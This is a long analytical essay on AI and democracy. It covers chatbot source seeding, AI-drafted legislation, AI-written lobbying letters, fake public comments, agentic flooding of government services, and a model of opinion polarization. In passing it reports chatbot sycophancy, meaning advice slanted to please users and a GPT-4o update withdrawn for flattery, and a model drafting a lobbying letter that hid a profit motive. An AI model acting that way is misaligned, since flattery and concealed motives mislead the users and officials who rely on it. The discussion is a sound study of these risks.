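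Some European parties told Facebook that they had changed their policies as well as their tone to make their positions do better on the platform. Hagey and Horwitz do not name the parties or the policies, so this is hard to check. If it is true, a ranking formula can affect politics without changing any voter's mind, because parties would offer different policies at the next election, even to people who never use Facebook.

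Engagement is a poor guide to what voters want. The Confederation won about 7% of the vote in 2019, yet it had more Facebook followers than any other Polish party, and in one week of 2020 it produced all 14 of the most popular posts by Polish parties. Comments can also be hostile. A BuzzFeed post about white people drew 16,000 comments partly because many readers were criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it.

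A politician who mistakes such numbers for support could adopt an unpopular position, and the resulting news coverage might make the position seem normal. Officials plausibly make this mistake because they have to judge public opinion from whatever signals reach them, though how often it changes a decision is unknown. Voters can also correct it, because a party that adopts positions popular in its comment section but not with the electorate should lose votes.

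### Writing for chatbots instead of readers

Chatbots create another route for feedback because many search the web before answering, and developers train them on text collected from it. A campaign or government can therefore publish pages for chatbots to find, even if hardly anyone reads them directly.

The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network in about a third of its tests. In a study published later that year in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found that only about 5% of the chatbot answers they examined repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to the network's sites.

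The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard tested claims that the network was known to spread, and wrote some of its prompts to draw out false answers. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots cited the network mostly when reliable sources had written little on the subject. The studies show that the chatbots of 2025 sometimes repeated such material, but neither tested whether the answers changed anyone's opinion.

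If chatbots are vulnerable mainly where coverage is thin, local politics is more exposed than a war that thousands of journalists report on. A judicial race may have only a few web pages about it, and a campaign could write most of them. Voters are also especially likely to ask chatbots for help with such races. Seeding is therefore a plausible tactic in small elections, but a campaign would have to guess which pages each chatbot will use, and the company that runs the chatbot can change that at any time.

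Chatbots would draw on one another's answers if people copied those answers into articles and posts that other chatbots then found. A claim that began on one website would then appear to have many independent sources. This process is a conjecture for political claims.

The evidence is firmer on what happens when language models learn from text that other models wrote. In a 2024 experiment published in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. Unusual content disappeared first, and the output became steadily less varied. Other researchers have found that keeping the original human text in the training data largely prevents this. Developers do keep human text, so a commercial model is unlikely to collapse this way by accident, but a milder loss of minority opinions would be harder to notice.

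### Government as an information-processing loop

Governments also depend on feedback. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes government as a loop with three stages. Citizens send demands and information by voting, protesting or writing to officials (input). Institutions weigh these and make decisions (processing). They then explain the decisions to the public, who can object or vote differently next time (feedback).

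The draft identifies seven ways in which AI could break the connections between these stages. For example, officials often treat a careful, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer cares about the issue. Once AI can write such a letter in seconds, officials can infer little from its quality, even if every letter comes from a real citizen. AI could also make official decisions too opaque to challenge. Both problems can arise even when the AI system works properly and everyone acts in good faith. The framework is conceptual and includes no estimate of how often any of this happens, so it is mainly useful for identifying where problems could arise.

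Two of the seven failures concern citizens' beliefs, and they seem to have opposite effects. If millions of people consult a few similar models, their opinions may converge on whatever those models tend to say. But chatbots may also tell people what they want to hear. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the argument, cites an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it had made the model too flattering. It also cites research in which people using AI-powered search on political topics sought confirmation of their views more than people using ordinary search did.

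The small model above can represent both possibilities. If a chatbot gives everyone the same answer, p is a constant, and the gap between any two people shrinks to β ÷ (α + β) of its original size. If α equals β, people who started at 0.2 and 0.8 and kept hearing 0.5 would end at 0.35 and 0.65. If the chatbot instead exaggerates what each person already thinks, p depends on q, and small differences can grow.

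The same company could cause either outcome by changing how much its chatbot adapts to the user. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say it is hard to predict which outcome will dominate. Researchers have observed flattery and uniform answers in the models, but the effects of both on a whole population are conjectural.

The model also leaves out the groups in which people form many of their political views. In a union, church or party, members influence their leaders and one another over years and learn which compromises they can accept. ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota, includes Christian congregations, Islamic centres, childcare providers and rural groups. When the Supreme Court ended the national right to abortion in 2022, some of the coalition's members were furious and others approved. The coalition stayed together because its leaders had met regularly for years to negotiate such differences.

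Feedback of this kind can hold a group's views steady against outside messages, much as a large β does in the model. It can also spread an outside message quickly if the group's leaders adopt it. Campaigns that use AI to send each member a separate appeal might win votes while giving people fewer reasons to negotiate with one another. This might weaken such groups over time, but that is a conjecture, and testing it would mean following whole organisations for years.

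## Can AI agents lobby governments?

Lobbying can succeed without changing public opinion. Someone who wants a particular law may need to persuade only a few dozen lawmakers, or the officials who write a regulation. Agentic lobbying means using AI agents to find opportunities to influence these people, and to draft, target and deliver the messages. AI already drafts bills, letters and public comments, but people still deliver most of them, and nobody has shown that AI-written messages changed an official decision.

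### The steps of a lobbying campaign

A lobbyist has to notice that a bill affects the client, work out whom to approach, draft a letter or an amendment, deliver it and follow up.

In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, Nay (2023) tested whether a language model could identify relevant bills and write lobbying letters. The model was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, released in the same month as ChatGPT. Given a summary of a bill in the US Congress and a company's description of its own business, it had to decide whether the bill might affect the company. It was correct for 75.1% of 485 pairs of bills and companies. Answering "no" every time would have scored 70.9%, because most bills do not concern most companies, so the model got only about 20 more pairs right. The previous model scored 52.2%.

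Nay calls the model's confidence ratings relatively well calibrated, but they look too high. The model rated its confidence above 90 out of 100 for 433 of the pairs, and only 79% of those answers were right.

For relevant bills, the model wrote to the lawmaker who had sponsored them. It wrote one letter on behalf of the drug company Alkermes about a bill to let Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans, negotiate drug prices. The first version praised price negotiation, which a drug company's lobbyist would not normally do. Nay then told the model that the company wanted higher profits and that the letter should give broader reasons for changes that served the company. In the new version, the model argued that negotiators should, as a matter of fairness, take the costs of research, manufacturing and marketing into account. The sponsor could inspect that argument and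 reject it, but the letter concealed the profit motive behind it.

Those results are now out of date. Current AI agents can read a whole bill, search the web and work on a task for hours, so they can probably find relevant bills without serious difficulty. They can also search public records, such as committee lists and past votes, to help work out whom to approach, but those records don't show which aide a lawmaker trusts. Software can send messages in bulk through email and web forms and answer the replies, but a meeting with a senior official is much harder to automate.

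### Small clauses and AI-drafted bills

Lobbying works best for some clients when few people notice it. In 2023 the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier argued that AI might be especially good at "microlegislation", small changes to a law that benefit a narrow interest. As an example of a hidden private benefit, they cited a 2013 Massachusetts bill to restrict the commercial use of schoolchildren's data. Privacy advocates liked the bill, but Microsoft's lobbyists had sought it to keep Google's document software out of classrooms.

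Sanders and Schneier forecast software that would propose many possible amendments, estimate what each would be worth to a client and select the most promising. One sentence in a tax bill can be worth millions, and it needs only a lawmaker willing to insert it, not public support. Writing a thousand candidate clauses is now easy, but the method's value depends on predicting how courts, officials and competitors would respond to each one, which is much harder.

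Congressional staff and outside groups already use Claude and ChatGPT to draft legislation, according to a Politico investigation described in *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* (Stan, 2026). The House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn lawmakers' ideas into legal text, has to correct these drafts. One person who had advised the office told Politico that fixing them takes longer than writing the bills from scratch.

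The office was already busy. In the Congress of 2023 and 2024 it prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three for every one that lawmakers introduced. It had 78 lawyers in 2025, 59% more than in the Congress that began in 2019, but their average experience had fallen by 22%. *Building the Canals Before the Flood* (Scully and Henderson, 2026), from the RadicalxChange Foundation, which campaigns for wider public participation, reports that requests to the office rose by 72% in the first sixty days of the current Congress.

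It is unclear how much of this work AI has caused. The 72% figure covers every kind of request, and the sixty days fell in early 2025, when newly elected members had many reasons to ask for bills. The complaint about AI drafts is based on accounts from people who deal with them, many of whom spoke anonymously, and not on a count. Their account is still plausible, because a draft that looks finished can contain a small mistake that changes what the law does, and a lawyer has to read every line to find it.

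AI has therefore made legislation easier to draft but not easier to enact. The office also does not protect Congress from microlegislation, because its job is to write what a member asks for, not to judge the policy's merits. Its lawyers would probably catch a wrong cross-reference but let through a well-written provision that favours one company.

### Do messages change lawmakers' votes?

A handful of messages can change votes on a little-known bill. In 2011 a coalition in Michigan campaigned for a law requiring public schools to adopt policies against bullying. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) describes an experiment that Bergan and Rick Cole built into the campaign. They randomly assigned state legislators to receive about 22, 33 or 65 phone calls from constituents, or none. A consulting firm phoned residents, described the bill and connected those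 who supported it to their legislator's office.

Legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. Those who received more calls were no more likely to support it than those who received fewer. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so seldom that a few calls are enough to influence them. He expects smaller effects on well-known and polarizing issues, where legislators already know what their party and voters want.

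An earlier experiment by Bergan in New Hampshire found an even larger effect. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, an online review of this research, about three emails per legislator raised support for a bill by 20 points. A New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, so three emails may matter more there than in the US Congress, where members were getting 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013.

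The review estimates that changing the outcome of one vote takes about 17,000 messages in Michigan's legislature and 2.2 million in Congress. An operator with an AI system could write that many in an afternoon. But the review's model covers only campaigns of ordinary size. It may not hold for larger ones because, as the Michigan experiment suggests, the first 22 calls may have all the effect, in which case thousands more would add nothing.

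Lawmakers also respond to better information about what their voters think. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals before a special session of the legislature in 2008. They gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote in line with local opinion than the ones who received nothing. Butler and Nickerson's figures were genuine, but a convincing false survey might have worked too, so someone who wanted to influence lawmakers might try to mislead them about public opinion.

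Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes an experiment in which Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether AI could write letters that pass as a constituent's. In 2020 they had students write left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control and taxes, and trained GPT-3 on these letters to write more. They then sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by the model, to about 7,200 state legislators.

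Legislators answered the AI's letters about two percentage points less often than human-written ones. Reply rates were nearly the same for gun control and health policy, but the AI's letters got about four points fewer replies on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Some of the AI's mistakes were obvious. One letter came from "Rebecca Johnson", who described herself as a single father. Current models rarely make such mistakes, so the gap has probably closed.

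However, an office may reply politely and ignore the request, and the experiment could not show whether either kind of letter affected what legislators did. The votes in Michigan and New Hampshire changed after contact from real constituents. Together the experiments suggest that a few invented constituents could influence an obscure state bill if nobody checked who they were, but they do not test this directly.

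### When letters become cheap to write

Once AI can write a careful letter in seconds, the letter is weaker evidence that its sender cares (see the previous section). In an example with invented numbers, a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that many constituents care about a bill, and then she receives many letters about it. How much she should change her estimate depends on how likely she was to receive that many letters even if few constituents cared.

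| | Letters take effort | Letters are nearly free |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a heavy mailbag if many constituents care | 80% | 90% |
| Chance of a heavy mailbag if few care | 10% | 60% |
| Chance that many care, given a heavy mailbag | 67% | 27% |

In the first case, the chance that many people care and write is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the chance that few care but the mailbag is heavy anyway is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The mailbag raises her estimate from 20% to 0.16 ÷ 0.24, or 67%. In the second case, the same mailbag raises it only to 27%, so she has little reason to act on it.

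Mass email campaigns had begun to cause this problem before language models did. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, a 2017 survey of state legislators, found that message volume had no effect on how they responded to prominent issues and a negative effect on less prominent ones. The paper argues that trust in the sender now matters more than the number of messages. Its evidence is self-reported, and legislators might not want to admit that message volume sways them. But it is compatible with the Michigan result, in which it mattered whether legislators heard from constituents at all, but not how many calls they received.

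An operator can therefore exploit letters only as long as lawmakers trust them. Once an office has learned to distrust its mail, it will discount letters from real constituents too. Kreps and Kriner expect legislators to rely more on district polls and public meetings. A member of Congress with a polling budget can do that more easily than a part-time state legislator.

### Fake comments on internet rules

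Before a US agency issues a regulation, it usually publishes a proposal and invites anyone to comment. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net-neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. It received about 22 million comments, most of them fake.

A campaign against the rules produced more than 8 million comments, and one college student who supported the rules produced about 7 million with an automated script. An investigation published by New York's attorney general in 2021 found that nearly 18 million comments were fake and that many used the names of real people without their consent. Kreps and Kriner note that only 6% of the comments were unique and that seven texts made up 38% of the total. This repetition made the fakes easy to spot, but a language model could have avoided it by wording each comment differently.

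The commission repealed the rules that December, but this doesn't show that the fake comments worked. Its chairman had proposed the repeal before the comments arrived, his party held the majority, and the two largest batches of fake comments came from opposite sides and were similar in size.

### The disputed campaign against a clean-air rule

A more recent case involves AI and the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in Southern California. In June 2025 its board voted seven to five against rules to phase out gas-fired water heaters and furnaces, a much closer vote than in the earlier case.

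Public records and agency staff confirm that more than 20,000 comments against Southern California's clean heat rules came through CiviClick, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that Government Technology republished. CiviClick advertises an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. The agency's spokesperson called the number of comments unusually high. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* reports that a public affairs consultant with industry ties had hired the company.

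The evidence on consent is weaker. Agency staff contacted a sample of the people whose names appeared on the comments, and at least three said they had not written to the agency, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026). Three denials are enough to justify an investigation but not to estimate how many of the 20,000 comments were submitted without consent. Some residents may have approved a message the platform drafted for them, which is a common campaign practice and different from using their names without asking. The environmental and health groups calling for an investigation acknowledge they do not know who paid for the campaign, how many people's names it misused or whether anyone broke the law.

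Accounts of its influence also differ. Planning Magazine wrote that the emails swayed the board, while the Los Angeles Times said only that they may have. After the vote, Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reported that board members were worried about the cost to property owners and manufacturers and the strain on the electric grid. The board members agreed to consider less strict options.

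The board members could have got these worries from the comments, from industry representatives or from their own experience. Two members voting differently would have reversed the result, so even a slight influence might have been decisive. But no comparable board voted on the same rules without the emails, so nobody can tell from the vote alone whether the emails mattered.

### Agentic flooding

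AI-written text can also affect a government by taking up its time. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) define "agentic flooding" as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that strains a public body. They searched for examples in 12 countries, using AI to collect candidates and a human reviewer to check them. They kept a case only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier to submit, demand had changed, and officials or a reputable outside source had blamed AI.

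Of 2,288 services considered, 84 passed, across 11 jurisdictions. Officials themselves pointed to AI in 58 of those 84. Cases in German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, rose 55% in 2025, and some letters to the courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. In Japan, the authorities blocked some internet addresses from submitting comments on an energy plan.

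The "agents" in these cases were mostly chatbots. In 87% of the cases, people used a language model to write the text and did the rest by hand. Schmitz and colleagues found no sign yet of widespread use of software that navigates government websites and files requests on its own. Such software would be harder to notice, though, because a form with short fields looks the same whoever fills it in, while a 40-page legal argument from someone without a lawyer stands out.

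Schmitz and colleagues do not claim to show that AI caused the surges or how much it increased demand. Only 25 of the cases include figures on volume over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed. They argue that if AI were not involved, many officials in different countries would have had to make the same mistake independently. But those officials all read news about AI, so their judgements are not fully independent. There is good evidence that officials in many places notice AI-written requests, but weaker evidence that AI explains the total number of requests.

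Most of these requests came from people contesting benefit decisions, suing over money or complaining about a service, usually in good faith, rather than from lobbying. A few cases involved organised campaigns, for instance to challenge large numbers of voter registrations. An opponent of an agency could use the same method to slow it down without persuading anyone. So far, though, the strain has been moderate, and the restrictions governments have tried seem to work.

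A dispute in Sydney shows how flooding and lobbying can overlap. A go-kart track could have lost its lease because of competing demands on the car park it uses. Its operator appealed for help on social media, and supporters using AI sent the council 3,682 submissions, almost all in favour of the track. The previous record for a development application was 800. Scully and Henderson, who report the case, repeat the operator's boast that the submissions came to 345,000 words and would take staff 45 days to read.

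The boast looks exaggerated. The average submission was about 94 words long, so one person reading 250 words a minute could finish them all in 23 hours. Sorting, checking and answering them would take longer, but a large city can manage three working days of reading. The submissions apparently came from people who really liked the track. AI made it easier for them to tell the council, which still had to decide how much weight to give 3,682 go-kart enthusiasts against everyone else who uses the car park.

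### Why the number of comments need not decide

A US agency that writes a regulation must by law consider the public's comments, and courts expect it to answer the significant ones. Comments are not counted as votes, so the agency can answer a million copies of one letter with a single reply, but it must also answer a lone engineer who finds an error in its calculations. When the FCC defended its decision on net neutrality, it cited particular comments by number. Earlier research could recover only about 1,200 matches between those comments and the agency's replies, although the FCC also answered many other comments in groups.

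In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments on US federal regulations from 2016 to 2026 and used language models to trace which ones the agencies took up. Where an agency changed a provision, it adopted the wording of 10.8% of the comments linked to that change and paraphrased another 11.8%. For newly added provisions, the figures were 26% and 32%. Similar wording does not prove that a comment caused the change, since the agency may have already planned the change or heard the same idea in a meeting. But the similarity suggests that a specific proposal has a real chance of entering a rule.

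Other research suggests that commenters have less influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) describes a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of the comments that agencies cited led to no change in the binding text. Agencies may cite a comment mainly to show a court that they considered it. The paper also reviews studies which found that mass campaigns have little measurable effect and that businesses and other well-funded commenters have more influence. A survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials found that they particularly valued data and technical recommendations.

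An operator who understood this would send a federal agency a few hundred long comments, each raising a different technical objection, rather than 20,000 short emails. The agency would have to answer every significant objection or risk losing in court, so the comments could delay a rule even if they persuaded nobody. This tactic is conjecture, but it fits the legal rules better than past mass campaigns did.

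Language models were not especially good at writing comments on proposed rules when Spangher and colleagues tested them. Only 18 to 30% of the models' feedback matched points that real commenters had made. The models tended to criticise proposals in general terms, without the citations, technical detail or personal experience that people supplied. A company could make up for this by giving the model its own data, so the commenters with the most information would benefit most from AI.

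Elected bodies are freer than agencies to respond to the size of a campaign. A city councillor can vote for a go-kart track simply because many people asked for it. The number of requests is therefore more likely to matter in a local council, or on an appointed board with political members, than in a federal agency whose lawyers are preparing for court.

### Access and money

Lobbyists arrange meetings as well as sending text, and money helps them get those meetings. Kalla and Broockman, in *Congressional Officials Grant Access to Individuals Because They Have Contributed to Campaigns*, tested this with a political group that wanted support for an environmental bill. According to the Scholars Strategy Network's summary, the group tried to arrange meetings between its members and 191 members of Congress. Everyone due to attend had donated to campaigns, but the group told only a randomly chosen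 set of offices about the donations. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to make themselves available when they knew they would be meeting donors.

An AI agent could have written all 191 requests, and better writing might have won a few more meetings. But every office received a request from the same group about the same bill, and the difference in access came from mentioning donations. Using AI to write requests does not give a group the advantage that donors have, and may even increase that advantage. If officials can no longer judge from a letter how much the writer cares, they may rely more on people they already know.

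A meeting does not guarantee influence either. *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023) reports four field experiments in which three professional lobbyists offered their expertise to members of two state legislatures. The researchers found no evidence that the lobbying changed the legislators' positions. The lobbyists met any given legislator only once or twice, and lobbyists often say that their influence depends on relationships built over years. If so, there is little reason to expect a better result from an AI system that sends a brilliant briefing from an unknown address.

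Larger studies also suggest small effects. *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025) compared the views of interest groups, members of Congress and their districts on four policy areas, using campaign contributions as a stand-in for contacts with lobbyists. Conservative groups mostly lobbied members from conservative districts, so lobbying often pushed members in a direction their voters already favoured. The estimated effect of lobbying on votes was modest.

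A modest effect can still be worth a lot to the client. A company that wants one sentence in a long bill does not need to change anyone's ideology, and voters may have no opinion about the sentence. Such a success would hardly show up in studies of recorded votes, because the bill would pass with or without it. AI could therefore have the most effect on lobbying, and leave the least evidence, when clients seek small private benefits.

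### Cheap drafting for people without lobbyists

Large companies could always pay for a well-written letter, so AI that makes such letters cheaper may help everyone else more. Nay suggests that AI could make lobbying more affordable for charities and individuals, though he also says that donations arguably matter more than anything a language model writes. Someone with a strong case but little education can now use AI to write a complaint that an official will understand.

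A surge in requests may then reflect needs that people hadn't raised before because the forms were too difficult. Schmitz and colleagues divide the burden of dealing with government into learning the rules, completing the steps and coping with the stress of repeated contact, and AI can reduce all three. Easier access also increased requests before AI. When Boston introduced an app for reporting problems such as potholes, reports rose by 33%, although the problems had presumably existed before the app.

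Governments can lower demand quickly by imposing fees, limits or compulsory visits to an office, but these measures deter poor and less confident people more than they deter a determined campaign. Governments had added such obstacles in 14 of the 84 cases. In 21, they had introduced AI tools of their own, for example to analyse large numbers of comments.

Scully and Henderson would rather see offices build the capacity to read more. They recommend software that groups messages by viewpoint and looks for positions that people who usually disagree both support. Ten thousand letters making the same point would then count as one view. To manipulate the results, an operator would have to fake a consensus among many different kinds of invented constituents, and the office would still need some way to check who was real. Scully and Henderson's organisation promotes such tools. Grouping messages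 this way would also hide how many people care, which elected politicians reasonably want to know.

Helping more people draft comments also does not guarantee a wider range of opinions. In tests by Spangher and colleagues, most models agreed most with the government's claims (in some cases 68% of them) and least with those of labour unions (in some cases only 26%). Telling the models to write as a particular kind of person did not solve the problem. If thousands of people ask a chatbot what to say about a proposed rule, their comments may unintentionally favour the agency that wrote it.

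In those tests, the model had to come up with the points itself. But a nurse who objects to a staffing rule can tell the chatbot what happens on her ward at night and ask it only to organize her account. Her comment would then contain first-hand evidence, which officials say they value and the models' own comments lacked.

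## What would leaders do if changing opinion became cheap?

Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, uses a mathematical model to argue that a ruling group with no rivals would often prefer an evenly divided public to one that mostly agrees with it. In the model, a narrow majority is easier to reverse when the group's aims change. If two opposed groups take turns in power, each may instead want broad agreement that the other would find too hard to undo.

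### Who chooses, and what it costs

In each period of the model, a ruling group wants one of two policies, 0 or 1. Which one it wants depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee, such as a war or a recession, and it wants policy 1 with probability π. To enact a policy, the group needs the support of at least half the public. If the public is evenly split, the group can enact either policy.

The group can also pay to change public support. Its payoff in one period is:

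payoff = H − c(p′ − p) if it gets the policy it wants, and −c(p′ − p) if it doesn't

Here p is the share of the public that supports policy 1 at the start, p′ is the share after the group tries to change it, and H is the value of getting the right policy. The cost c is the same in both directions, and doubling the size of a shift more than doubles its cost. The group also cares about later periods, though somewhat less than about the present, and p′ becomes the next period's p.

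Kunievsky leaves the group's motives open, so it could be a government that wants the best policy for everyone or one that wants to enrich its friends. Polarization in this model means only how close the public is to an even split. A country divided 50–50 on a question nobody cares about is therefore fully polarized, and hatred between the camps doesn't affect the measure.

### Why a secure group might want a divided public

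Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of the public supports tariffs. The ruling group wants tariffs this year, but there is a 50% chance that it will want free trade next year, the final year of the example. Getting the policy it wants is worth 10 to the group each year, and both years count equally. Shifting opinion costs 100 × (change)², with the change written as a fraction, so a shift of 10 percentage points costs 1 and a shift of 20 costs 4.

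If the group leaves opinion alone, it has an even chance of having to pay 4 next year to bring support for tariffs down to 50%, so its expected cost is 2. If it lowers support to 60% now, it pays 1 this year and has an even chance of paying another 1 next year, for an expected cost of 1.5. Lowering support to about 63% now gives the lowest expected cost, 1.33. The group therefore pays to weaken support for a policy it currently favours.

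Kunievsky proves that if the contest has no end date, a single ruling group never moves opinion away from an even split, and stays at one once it gets there. The result depends on the group's aims being uncertain. If the chance of wanting free trade next year were only 10%, the group in the example would lower support to 68%, and if there were no chance, it would do nothing. The result also depends on each extra point of opinion change costing more than the last. If every point cost the same, the group would have no reason to act early, because it would pay the full price now for a change it might never need.

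Kunievsky also argues that cheaper persuasion speeds up the move towards an even split, but his proof holds the value of future positions fixed, which amounts to assuming that persuasion is cheaper only this year. If the cost falls permanently, later reversals become cheaper too, so leaders have less reason to prepare for them. In the example, halving the cost in both years leaves the best choice at 63%. Cheaper persuasion can still make it worthwhile to intervene when it otherwise wouldn't be. In Kunievsky's numerical results, which allow for permanent changes in cost, a group facing lower costs intervenes from a much wider range of starting positions.

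### Why rivals might prefer agreement

In the second version of the model, two groups alternate in power. In any given year they want opposite policies, and only the group in office can shift opinion. An even split is no longer useful to that group, because its rival will take over and choose the policy without having to shift opinion.

The first group would rather leave behind a majority so large that reversing it costs the rival more than the policy is worth. Kunievsky calls the nearest such positions "semi-lock" points, which lie at ½ + Δ and ½ − Δ, where c(Δ) = H. In the tariff example, Δ is about 32 points, so the first group raises support from 70% to 82%, at a cost of 1.35. The rival then leaves tariffs in place, and the first group has an even chance of still wanting them.

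The table shows the first group's best choice in the example as persuasion gets cheaper.

| Cost of a 10-point shift | One group in power both years | Two groups taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Leaves support at 70% | Leaves support at 70% |
| 1 | Lowers it to 63% | Raises it to 82% |
| 0.5 | Lowers it to 63% | Raises it to 95% |
| 0.2 | Lowers it to 63% | Leaves it at 70% |

In the top row, a 70% majority is already too large for the rival to reverse. In the bottom row, no majority is safe, because the rival could overturn even unanimous support at a cost of only 5. The first group therefore stops trying to protect its policy, and the rival brings support down to 50% whenever it wants free trade. With two rivals, cheaper persuasion can thus unite the public at first and divide it later.

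Kunievsky's simulations of a long contest also end in an even split when persuasion is cheap, while large majorities can persist when it is expensive. He computed these results for particular costs and did not prove them in general.

The second version oddly assumes that the groups alternate in power whatever the public thinks. A real government that could raise support for its policies to 82% would probably try to use the same methods to win the next election. Kunievsky acknowledges that the model also leaves out the harm that division does to a country. A ruler who fears riots might try to build agreement even if it made later changes of policy harder.

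### Can leaders choose how opinion is divided?

Both versions assume that leaders know how much each shift in opinion will cost and get exactly the shift they pay for. Real campaigns struggle to predict which advertisements will persuade people, so they have to guess the cost.

Even a small error matters when support is near 50%. Suppose a government aims for exactly half, and the result typically misses by about 3 points (one standard deviation). It would lose its majority half the time. To be 95% sure of a majority, it would have to aim for 55%, and reversing the policy later with the same safety margin would mean moving opinion by 10 points. A cautious government would therefore keep the public less evenly divided than the model predicts.

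A government may also need people to vote, protest or obey a rule, rather than just support a policy. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the chatbots that changed attitudes most were not the best at getting signatures. A government therefore could not estimate the cost of getting people to act from the cost of changing their opinions.

Opinion in the model also stays where the last group left it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, only about a seventh of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. If the rise from 70% to 82% faded as much, support would be back to about 72% when the rival took over. The rival could then reverse the policy at a cost of less than 5, and the first group would have gained almost nothing from its investment. Schooling or years of state broadcasting, which Kunievsky's model also covers, might have more durable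 effects, but AI has not made those methods cheap.

People also respond differently to the same campaign. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 participants talked to chatbots that argued from political values. Moderates who were open to other people's arguments seemed easiest to convince, while some people with extreme views became more entrenched when the chatbot disagreed with them. The finding about entrenchment is exploratory, based on a reading of the conversations. If it holds, a government that tried to build agreement might persuade moderates but make its strongest opponents more entrenched.

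The technology does not inherently favour division. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, found in two experiments with representative US samples that AI chatbots could bring opinions closer together. Division can also arise without anyone planning it. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* models an AI adviser whose objective is both to be accurate and to please the user, so it slants its advice towards the user's politics. Users who don't realise this treat the slant as information, and their opinions move further apart. Those who do realise it can correct for the slant, but they still learn less. An evenly divided country is therefore weak evidence that its leaders wanted it to be divided.

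### Do rival persuaders cancel out?

In Kunievsky's model, the opposition can't persuade anyone until it takes office. Real parties try to persuade people at the same time, so their efforts might cancel out.

In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested how people's opinions changed when they saw different combinations of arguments about limiting urban growth and about a hate group's right to hold a rally. An argument's strength mattered more than how often people saw it, and repeating a weak argument did not make up for its weakness. Competition between the sides changed the arguments' effects on opinion but did not eliminate them.

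Their *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010) also tested the effect of timing in experiments on urban growth and the Patriot Act, a US anti-terrorism law. Opposing messages cancelled each other out when people received them together. When the messages came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the first had faded. But people who evaluated each message carefully as they received it tended to stick with their earlier opinion.

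Because the effects of chatbots fade, the side that speaks last could have a large advantage. Suppose two opposing conversations, held a month apart, would each move someone by 10 points. If 40% of the first effect is left after that month, the person ends up 6 points towards the second side. In an election, both campaigns know the date and can save their money for the last days, but in a legislature, whoever schedules the vote can decide who speaks last.

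Most of the large AI experiments cannot test whether opposing messages cancel out, because each participant heard only one side. This includes the 2024 presidential experiment, as AIhub describes it. A closer test is *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), in which 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds. In others, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random. Every copy could cite reference sources.

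After hearing both sides, people's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. People who heard both sides also changed their answers less often, in about 26% of sessions compared with 37%. The single adviser was most harmful when it argued against a person's correct answer, because people then abandoned that answer about half the time.

The two AI debaters therefore partly cancelled each other out, and their remaining influence favoured the truth. That is encouraging for disputes about facts. But these claims had known answers, while disputes over abortion or taxes depend largely on values and may have no correct answer. The participants also had to listen to both sides, which voters rarely do.

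### When one side keeps an advantage

Opposing campaigns cancel out only if they reach the same people with about equal force. Suppose each campaign moves everyone it reaches by 2 points, but the richer one reaches 60% of voters and the other reaches 20%. If the effects simply subtract, average opinion moves 0.8 points towards the richer side. If both sides use the same AI technology and it makes their campaigns twice as persuasive, the shift doubles to 1.6 points.

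Cheap AI could, however, give a small charity or a group of activists an advocate as persuasive as a large company's, as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* points out. This evens out the quality of the arguments but not the number of people who hear them.

Two sides using the same model may not be equally persuasive, either. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that one candidate's chatbot in the presidential experiment moved the other candidate's supporters by almost 4 points, while the opposing chatbot had an effect of about 2.3 points. Science News attributes the larger effect to the pro-Trump chatbot, but AIhub attributes it to the pro-Harris one, so these accounts don't establish which side had the advantage.

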